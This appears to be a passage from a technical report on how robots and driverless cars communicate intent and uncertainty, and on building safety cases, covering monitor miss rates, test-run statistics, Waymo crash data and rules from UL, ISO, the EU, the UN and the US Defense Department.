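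With two goals, the formula can also reward larger detours without limit. The researchers therefore capped the size of the detour and tested seven versions on 297 people. Legibility improved up to a moderate cap and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident and more often right about the robot's goal with the moderate detour than with either the straight path or the largest detour. With the largest, they were more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

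### Whether legible movement helps people work with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with the robot using legible paths, predictable paths, and "functional" paths, which came from a standard planner that only avoids collisions and reaches the goal.

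When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. The task as a whole was not clearly shorter, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, legible movement had no advantage because the direct path already made the goal clear.

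Functional movement was by far the worst for coordination. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the researchers generated several functional paths and picked the least legible. A greater safety concern is that people read intentions into these paths, which the planner had built from random samples. One participant thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and another said it had "tricked me". When a robot's movements are planned without regard for observers, people may still infer an intention from them, and it may be the wrong one.

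Participants also rated the legible paths as at least as predictable as the direct ones. But when 16 other people watched the movements without having to guess the goal, they chose the direct path as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. People who find a movement helpful may decide afterwards that they expected it, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether they could have predicted it.

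#### When the goal belongs to the user

The user of an assistive robot arm steers it with a joystick, while software infers which object they are aiming for and helps them reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell which one the software has inferred, and has to keep steering in case it is wrong.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, choose the arm's movements so that they reveal the inferred goal. Planning a legible path in advance would not work, because the user may change direction at any moment. Thirty times a second, their software instead picks the movement a with the highest value of

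λ × [log π(a | inferred goal) − log π(a | closest rival)] − distance left to the inferred goal.

Here π(a | goal) is the probability that a person with that goal would make movement a, the closest rival is the other goal that best fits the movement, and λ is the weight given to legibility.

In a simulation with two objects, 20 people said halfway through each attempt which goal they thought the software had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with standard assistance, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 96% with a moderate λ and 99% with a high one, although some people found the high setting too assertive. On a real arm, 15 people reached for boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% but lengthened the average reach from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

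Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the software is confident but wrong. Legible movement should expose the mistake sooner, but the arm also takes more control as the software's confidence rises. With their settings, if the software is 90% confident and the arm is close to the object, the user's command counts for 30% of the movement and the software's for 70%. The user can lower that confidence by steering the other way, but has to work against the arm until it drops. For someone with limited strength or control, this extra effort could outweigh the effort saved when the software is right.

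### Adding legibility to learned policies

A policy that learns from demonstrations copies their paths, which may be direct but leave the robot's intent unclear. Retraining a large policy to be legible would take a lot of resources. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) leave the trained policy unchanged and add small networks that adjust its output. Their method, SCDP, works with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a movement much as flow matching does.

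They trained one small network on the most legible fifth of 200 demonstrations and another on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, the software checks whether another object lies inside an ellipse drawn around the path to the goal. If one does, it uses the legible network. Otherwise, it uses the efficient one. The table gives results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. On each scale, 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the demonstrations. Legibility Diffuser is an earlier method that always steers away from the other object.

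| Policy | Close blocks: separation from the wrong block | Close blocks: efficiency | Separate blocks: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| SCDP | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

SCDP is somewhat less legible than Legibility Diffuser but avoids its very long paths. When no detour is needed, SCDP takes a shorter path than the unmodified policy. All three policies reached the goal in more than 98% of attempts. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran SCDP on a real arm, where computing a movement took about 5 seconds with or without the added networks.

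In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) make legibility a continuous setting instead of a switch. The scale runs from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (direct) to 1 (as legible as possible). One network draws a path with the requested legibility, and a second turns the path into robot actions. At the top setting, the method matched Legibility Diffuser in simulated reaching tasks. Settings below 0 deliberately make the robot harder to read, which Shi and colleagues suggest could be useful against an adversary. Engineers should probably disable those settings on a robot that works among people.

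Neither paper tested whether people could identify the goal sooner. Both used geometric scores, and the score for separation rewards any distance from the wrong object. A hand that backed away from the table would score well without showing where it was going. SCDP also can't be expected to move more legibly than its demonstrations. Its developers generated those demonstrations from curves of many shapes, so a fifth of them were legible. The recordings used to train a typical VLA may contain few legible movements, and a VLA's input is camera images instead of a list of two known positions.

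### Showing that a task is beyond the robot

A robot that can't lift a heavy cup may simply stop with its gripper around it, leaving people to guess whether it is stuck, broken or waiting. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) have the robot act out the attempt. The gripper stays where it is while the elbow, shoulder and base move the way the gripper would have moved, so the robot with the cup raises its elbow as if straining to lift.

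The software searches for a smooth, collision-free movement that minimizes

−Σ ‖m‖ ‖g‖ (cos θ)^k.

The sum runs over the body parts, m is how far and in what direction a part moves, g is the movement the gripper should have made, and θ is the angle between them. A larger k makes direction matter more relative to size. With the k of 3 used in the tests, a movement 60 degrees off counts an eighth as much as one of the same size in the right direction. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns at moderate speed and repeats this twice, because people in two preliminary studies found that version clearest.

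In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the acted attempts, and half saw the robot repeatedly reach the point of failure and back away. Of those who saw the acted attempts, 95% picked the right goal from four options, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failures. The acted-attempt group also ranked the true cause of failure higher among five possible causes, with an average rank of 2.0 compared with 3.0. The benefit was largest for pushing, where a hand resting against a shelf gave little indication of the goal, and smaller for the cup, where the reach already suggested it.

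Computing a movement takes between half a second and a few seconds, so a robot could compute one after detecting the problem. But the method covers only tasks in which the gripper can't move any further. It can't show that a grasp has failed or that the robot doesn't recognize what it sees. It also requires a runtime monitor to detect the failure.

### Showing doubt through hesitation

A robot can be physically able to do a task and still be unsure whether it should. People often show this kind of uncertainty by hesitating. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) describes work in which researchers measured how people's hands accelerate when two people reach for the same object, and turned the pattern into a robot movement that observers might distinguish from an abrupt stop. It also reports that Hough and Schlangen found observers could judge a robot's uncertainty more reliably when the robot expressed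 it through the way it acted.

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, try to make a robot arm show more than one kind of doubt. They describe its behaviour on two scales. Commitment is how far the arm moves towards or away from its goal, and vigilance is how much of its movement goes into looking around and checking. The arm looks confident when commitment is high and vigilance is low, and curious when both are high. Near the middle of the scales, it moves forwards and back and looks hesitant. An arm that retreats while keeping watch looks afraid, and one that does neither is inactive.

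The software builds these states from approaches, pauses, retreats, probing movements and twitches, and can vary details such as where the arm points and how much it shivers. In a video study, the intended state was the most common answer for every movement, and people chose it more often than chance. This shows that people can recognize the movements when asked to label them, but noticing a hesitant arm while doing another job is harder.

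A pause, like a single confidence score, doesn't show whether the robot doubts the instruction, its grip or what it sees. According to Bector and colleagues, pauses can change what people assume about the object the robot is handling. Observers in another study took hesitant movement as a sign of lower competence. A pause is a good way to get someone's attention, but the robot then needs words or a display to explain the problem.

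It matters most that movements expressing doubt reflect the robot's actual uncertainty. Bector and colleagues present their results as a basis for generating such movements autonomously, so a developer would still have to connect them to a real uncertainty estimate. If that estimate is badly calibrated, the movement can mislead people just as an inaccurate confidence report can. Standards offer little guidance. ISO 10218-2:2025, the international standard for industrial robots that work alongside people, covers speed, separation and contact force, but not how a robot should communicate its intent or confidence.

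### Lights, displays and sounds on driverless vehicles

Pedestrians and drivers often settle who goes first by making eye contact. A driverless car can't do this, so manufacturers and researchers have tried external signals, such as light strips, written messages and tones, to indicate what the car is about to do. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and cites an experiment by Faas and colleagues in which pedestrians began to cross earlier and felt safer when the car clearly signalled that it would yield.

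Crossing earlier is useful if the car does stop, but it also means that the pedestrian has spent less time checking whether the car is slowing down. The main objection to such signals is that people may trust them more than the vehicle's reliability justifies. Suppose the driverless cars in a city signal to pedestrians 100,000 times a day, and one signal in 10,000 is wrong. Ten people a day would then see a car signal that it will yield and keep going. How many of them got hurt would depend on how many still watched the car itself, and a long run of correct signals gives people less reason to do so.

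A car's signal light is controlled by the same software that may have misread the scene. If the car signals that it is yielding to a woman on the left kerb, a man on the right whom its sensors have missed may think the light is meant for him. The problem is worse in a crowd, where the car may yield to one person while its software predicts that the others will wait. A light that means "I am stopping" is therefore safer than one that means "you can cross", because the software can tell whether the car is stopping but can't be sure that it is safe to cross.

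Designers can also link the signal to measured braking instead of the car's plan. People would see the signal a little later, but it would no longer appear before the car had begun to brake. Braking earlier and more firmly than necessary also shows people that the car is stopping. It needs no light, and even people who have never learned the signal can understand it, but it makes the trip slower, just as taking the longer path slows a robot hand.

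Clearer communication could also make the car's planning easier. Cooke and colleagues argue that people who are unsure what a vehicle will do hesitate, slow down or change their minds, and so become harder to predict. The car then has to plan for more possible movements and drive more cautiously, which may make people even less sure what it will do.

A clear signal from a robot may answer only part of what people want to know. In research that Cooke and colleagues cite, people who understood where a delivery drone would drop its package could still be unsure whether it was safe to approach. People also found a drone's straight approaches less predictable than curved ones, contrary to the assumption behind shortest-path models. Developers therefore have to test movements for each kind of robot with the people who will be near it, from where those people will stand.

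## Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "this robot can deliver medicines on the third floor with acceptable risk", into narrower claims that engineers can test. Engineers cite uncertainty estimates, alarms and fallbacks as reasons to believe that a particular hazard is under control.

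### Hazards, triggers and operating conditions

Older safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken wire or a crashed program. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. The Uber crash in Tempe is an example, since the car logged no sensor or system fault. The standard calls the circumstances that set off such harm "triggering conditions". Engineers handle the known ones by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and they test widely to find others.

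Suppose a hospital wants a delivery robot that uses a camera and a neural network to detect people. One hazard is that the robot drives into someone it has not detected. Triggering conditions might include low sun reflecting off a polished floor, a patient in a pale gown who has fallen against a pale wall, or a power cut that leaves only emergency lighting.

The hospital then has to define the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For this robot, it could be the main corridors of one floor, in normal lighting, with a dry floor and no fire alarm sounding. Someone or something has to check each condition. If the robot can't detect a wet floor, the cleaners have to keep the robot away from wet areas.

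In California, a manufacturer of driverless cars names the domain when it applies for a permit. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must apply again before expanding the area.

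When Waymo sought to carry passengers in more of the state, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as in the San Francisco power cut. The commission's staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the DMV and approved the expansion in August 2026, though they had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. The objection shows why a domain should include, besides a map, the infrastructure a robot depends on, such as working traffic lights and enough people to answer its requests.

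### A fragment for one hazard

The next step is to work out what the hospital robot must detect, and how soon. Suppose it travels at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and takes 0.5 seconds to start braking. It covers 0.75 metres before the brakes act and another 0.75 metres while braking, and takes 1.5 seconds in total to stop. In that time, someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 2.25 metres. The robot must therefore detect that person at least 3.75 metres away.

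In good light, the robot detects people up to 8 metres away. If low sun suddenly blinds the camera, someone could be just beyond that distance, with the gap closing at 3 m/s. That gap would shrink from 8 to 3.75 metres in 1.4 seconds, so a monitor has that long to detect that the camera is blinded.

Someone who steps out of a doorway 2 metres ahead leaves too little time at this speed. At 0.5 m/s, the same calculation gives a required distance of 1.6 metres, so the robot has to slow down near doors. The fragment of the safety case might then look like this:

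| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps to mapped corridors, at up to 1.5 m/s, or 0.5 m/s near doors | Speed and position logs, including attempts to send it elsewhere | Builders add a door that is not on the map |
| In normal light, it fails to detect a person in time in at most one run in 1,000 | Trials with people walking, in wheelchairs and on the floor | The trials leave out a common posture or type of clothing |
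| If glare blinds the camera, the monitor raises an alarm within 1.4 seconds | Runs past every window when the sun is lowest | The team tests only in summer |
| After an alarm, the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more | Brake tests with a full load on the smoothest floor | The tyres wear down |
| A stopped robot does not create a worse hazard | Trials with hospital beds and an evacuation drill | The robot stops in front of a fire door |

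The third column matters most to a reviewer because it lists specific ways to challenge each claim. It also shows what the hospital has to keep checking after the robot starts work. The glare claim covers only one cause of missed people. To rely on the monitor to catch misses from other causes, the hospital needs evidence of how many of those the monitor catches.

### What a monitor may be credited with

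Suppose the robot's controller fails in one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses one failure in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected failure in 10,000 runs. That result is correct only if the monitor's misses are independent of whatever makes the controller fail, and they probably aren't independent if the controller and monitor use the same camera. The invented figures below describe a million runs, 1% of them in low sun.

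| Light | Runs | Controller failures | Share the monitor misses | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 990,000 | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| Low sun | 10,000 | 300 | 90% | 270 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 34% | 340 |

An engineer who tested the monitor on staged failures, 1% of them in low sun, would measure a miss rate of 10.8% and predict 108 undetected failures. The actual number is 340, or about one in 2,900 runs. In general, if f is the probability that the controller fails in a given situation and m is the probability that the monitor would miss the failure, then

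undetected failure rate = average f × average m + covariance of f and m.

The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both the controller and the monitor. Here it accounts for 232 of the 340 undetected failures. Even a monitor that never missed a failure in normal light would leave 270 undetected. Adding a lidar could help far more, because low sun affects it much less than a camera.

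A controller and its monitor can fail together, even with separate sensors, if their networks learned from the same data. If the training recordings contain nobody lying on the floor, the controller may treat a fallen patient as part of the floor, and the monitor may fail to flag the error. Two policies fine-tuned from one base model can also share errors, which a monitor that compares them may miss.

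The safety case should also count only the alarms that prevent harm. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of failures, 80% of those alarms come early enough, and the robot's response works 95% of the time. The monitor then prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 68% of the failures from causing harm. This reduces the risk by a factor of about three, rather than the factor of ten that the 90% detection rate alone would suggest.

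Staged failures can also be easier to detect than real ones, as they were for the surgical monitor that Huang and colleagues built. A safety case that used the monitor's miss rate on staged failures would understate the risk from real ones by a factor of about nine.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

If a robot fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 30,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If the robot fails during testing, the engineer needs more runs to support the same claim.

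| Failures observed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Runs needed to support a rate below one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

Testing the controller and the monitor separately and multiplying the results saves little time if the monitor is tested only on real failures. To show that the monitor misses at most one real failure in ten, the engineer needs at least 29 real failures, and the monitor must catch them all. At one failure per 1,000 runs, that takes about 29,000 runs, almost as many as testing the combined system directly. Staging the failures saves most of this time, but the safety case then depends on the assumption that the controller and the monitor fail independently.

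Twenty hospital robots that each make 100 runs a day would complete 30,000 runs in 15 days. But evidence that they injure someone in fewer than one run in 10 million would require 30 million runs without an injury, which would take 41 years. For harm this rare, the safety case has to rely on other evidence, such as tested brakes, a low speed limit and counts of near misses.

The formula also requires runs that are independent and representative of later use. A two-week trial in June gives no information about how the robots perform in low winter sun, however many runs they make. Similarly, 30,000 trips along the same two corridors provide less evidence about the rest of the hospital than 30,000 trips spread across it would.

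### What Waymo's mileage supports

Waymo has far more evidence than any hospital could collect. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
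|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper limit for a count of three is 7.8 crashes, 87% below the human benchmark. Three could be an undercount, because Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't obtain the police report in time. Even with ten more such crashes, the rate would be less than a quarter of the human one.

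The injury crash figure for human drivers includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Even without this adjustment, Waymo would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the only city where Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's own data through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different period and kind of crash.

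The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. The 88 front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes. The published totals do not show how often the Waymo car was in front, or whether it had braked unnecessarily. A company that uses cautious stops in its safety case would need this information.

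The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. Even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would support only the conclusion that the rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the overall US road death rate. That national rate includes motorways and rural roads, so it isn't a fair benchmark for city streets.

The results also apply only where Waymo has driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads a limitation. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says a comparison with only unimpaired drivers would be useful, but nobody has good data on how many miles they drive.

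Waymo uses its safety case, not these figures, to decide before release whether a new version is safe enough. It later uses the crash record to check whether the process works.

### Why retraining weakens old evidence

A failure rate measured on one version of a robot's software applies to the next version only if someone can justify carrying it over. Retraining can change a network's output for any input, including inputs the old version handled well. If the hospital retrains its robot after 30,000 runs without a failure and then completes 3,000 more without one, the new version's own record supports only a failure rate below one in 1,000.

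The same calculation applies to Waymo, whose total grew by roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, a software version used for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles. Even with no serious-injury crashes, those miles alone would support only the claim that the version's rate is below 0.13 per million miles, about 40% below the human benchmark. The 95% reduction comes from miles driven by a series of versions, so it does not establish the current version's rate.

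Engineers can recover some of the old evidence by running the new version on recorded scenes, especially those in which an earlier version failed. This shows whether old problems have returned, but it is less likely to find new ones. People in a recording can't react to what the new version does. Engineers also need to recalibrate the thresholds for uncertainty scores, because retraining may change the range of the scores.

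A change of hardware raises the same questions. Waymo's 2026 expansion in California included a new vehicle, the Ojai. If its cameras or brakes differ from those of the earlier cars, Waymo has to explain in the safety case which results from those cars still apply.

### What standards and laws require

Several voluntary documents explain how to build a safety case. UL 4600, a standard from the US safety organization UL for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not set an acceptable failure rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

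The University of York publishes two free methods for building a safety case. AMLAS guides engineers through the safety argument for a single machine-learning component, from its safety requirements to its deployment. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in its environment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works with them. The paper gives aviation companies guidance but is not law.

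#### UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved a global technical regulation and a UN regulation on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the UN regulation on July 30. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

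UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to maintain an audited safety management system and show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The car has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is stricter than Waymo's published benchmark because that benchmark uses the average human crash rate, which includes people who were drunk or looking at a phone.

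Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's requirement that tests give "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the limits of the operational design domain. The tests must also include situations in which the car has to start a fallback response. The quoted passages treat real-world testing as one of three sources of evidence, alongside simulation and test tracks, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence. But a large total mileage can't replace tests of situations that didn't occur during those miles.

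#### EU law after the 2026 changes

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It did so partly because the technical standards were late.

The same amendment changed how the EU regulates AI in machines such as the hospital robot. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to these machines. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. That regulation takes effect on January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A robot sold in 2027 will have to meet general safety requirements, but the detailed AI requirements may come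 more than a year later. EUROGIP notes that the effect of the AI requirements will depend on how the Commission writes them.

Manufacturers of products that the AI Act still covers directly may keep selling a model introduced before the deadline without meeting the new requirements, unless they significantly change its design. If retraining counts as a significant change, a manufacturer could have a reason not to correct a known weakness.

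#### US rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. To comply, the weapon needs a way to detect that it can't stay within those limits.

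The directive also requires the military to test software changes made after the main operational tests, to make sure that they have not weakened critical safety features. If the weapon was subject to senior review, a substantially different algorithm, mission or set of targets requires a new one. Officials can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews of the text. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline has passed, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

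#### Comparing the requirements

| Document | Monitoring | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Measures that show during use whether the safety case's claims still hold | A safety case that an independent assessor can examine |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Monitoring of AI after release | A documented safety argument for the AI |
| AMLAS | Checks during use on the assumptions behind the component | Recorded reasons for the choice of data and model |
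| SACE | Detecting when the system leaves its intended operating conditions | A safety argument for the whole system |
| EASA concept paper | Checks that inputs and outputs stay within stated limits | Explanations suited to the user, and recorded data |
| UN regulation | Fallback responses in the car, and monitoring of its performance by the manufacturer | Recorded safety data that authorities can examine |
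| EU Machinery Regulation | Alerts to the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine about dangerous situations | Information that shows the supervisor what the machine is doing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, and monitoring by the manufacturer after sale | Instructions that state accuracy and known limitations |
| Directive 3000.09 | Ending the engagement or asking the operator, and monitoring for changed conditions | Clear feedback on system status, and technology that relevant staff can audit |

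These requirements are less specific than the levels of transparency in IEEE 7001. None of the binding rules appears to require a robot to calculate a calibrated probability that it is wrong. A manufacturer could meet many of them with simple range checks, logs and a warning light. Under the rules that rely on a safety case, the manufacturer chooses the evidence and the assessor judges whether it is good enough.

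### Whether learned uncertainty estimates count as evidence

Safety engineers can disagree about how much a learned uncertainty estimate should count in a safety case. The argument for counting it is that safety cases already accept similar evidence. An assessor who accepts a measurement of how often a neural network misses people would be inconsistent to reject a measurement of how often a second network misses failures merely because the second network is also learned.

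Learned estimates can also help with hazards that nobody has listed. An engineer can write a fixed check for low sun only after thinking of it, but the error-predicting network that Rabiee and Biswas built did not need a list of hazards. False alarms also do little harm when a robot is slow and can safely stop anywhere.

The best argument against counting uncertainty estimates as safety evidence is that they are least reliable where they matter most. A person detector has to work in the conditions engineers tested, but an uncertainty estimate also has to work in other conditions, where there is little data to show whether it does. Conformal prediction has the same problem because its guarantee doesn't cover those conditions.

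Opponents can also point to run-time assurance as an alternative. It still relies on the robot's sensors, but engineers can state in advance what it does and check that it does so.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a safety case can rely on the uncertainty estimate to justify a riskier way of operating. If the hospital robot is safe enough at 0.5 m/s without the estimate, adding it requires little proof beyond checking that unnecessary stops cause no harm. The disagreement becomes serious when the hospital wants to use the estimate to justify 1.5 m/s, because if the estimate failed and the robot hit someone, it would do so with nine times the kinetic energy.

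It seems reasonable for a safety case to credit an uncertainty estimate only with what it has achieved on the robot's real failures, in the stated conditions and with the current software. If the estimate caught 29 of 29 failures, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 10%, so the case could claim a tenfold reduction in risk. If it caught 26 of 29, the limit would be about 25%, and the case could claim only a fourfold reduction. The estimate should get no credit for unfamiliar conditions where it hasn't been tested.

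The hospital could collect that evidence without first trusting the estimate. It could run the robot at 0.5 m/s, record every scene the estimate flags, and review a random sample of the others for failures the estimate missed. The flagged scenes would also help engineers find new triggering conditions. The hospital could then decide whether the estimate had caught enough real failures to justify a higher speed.
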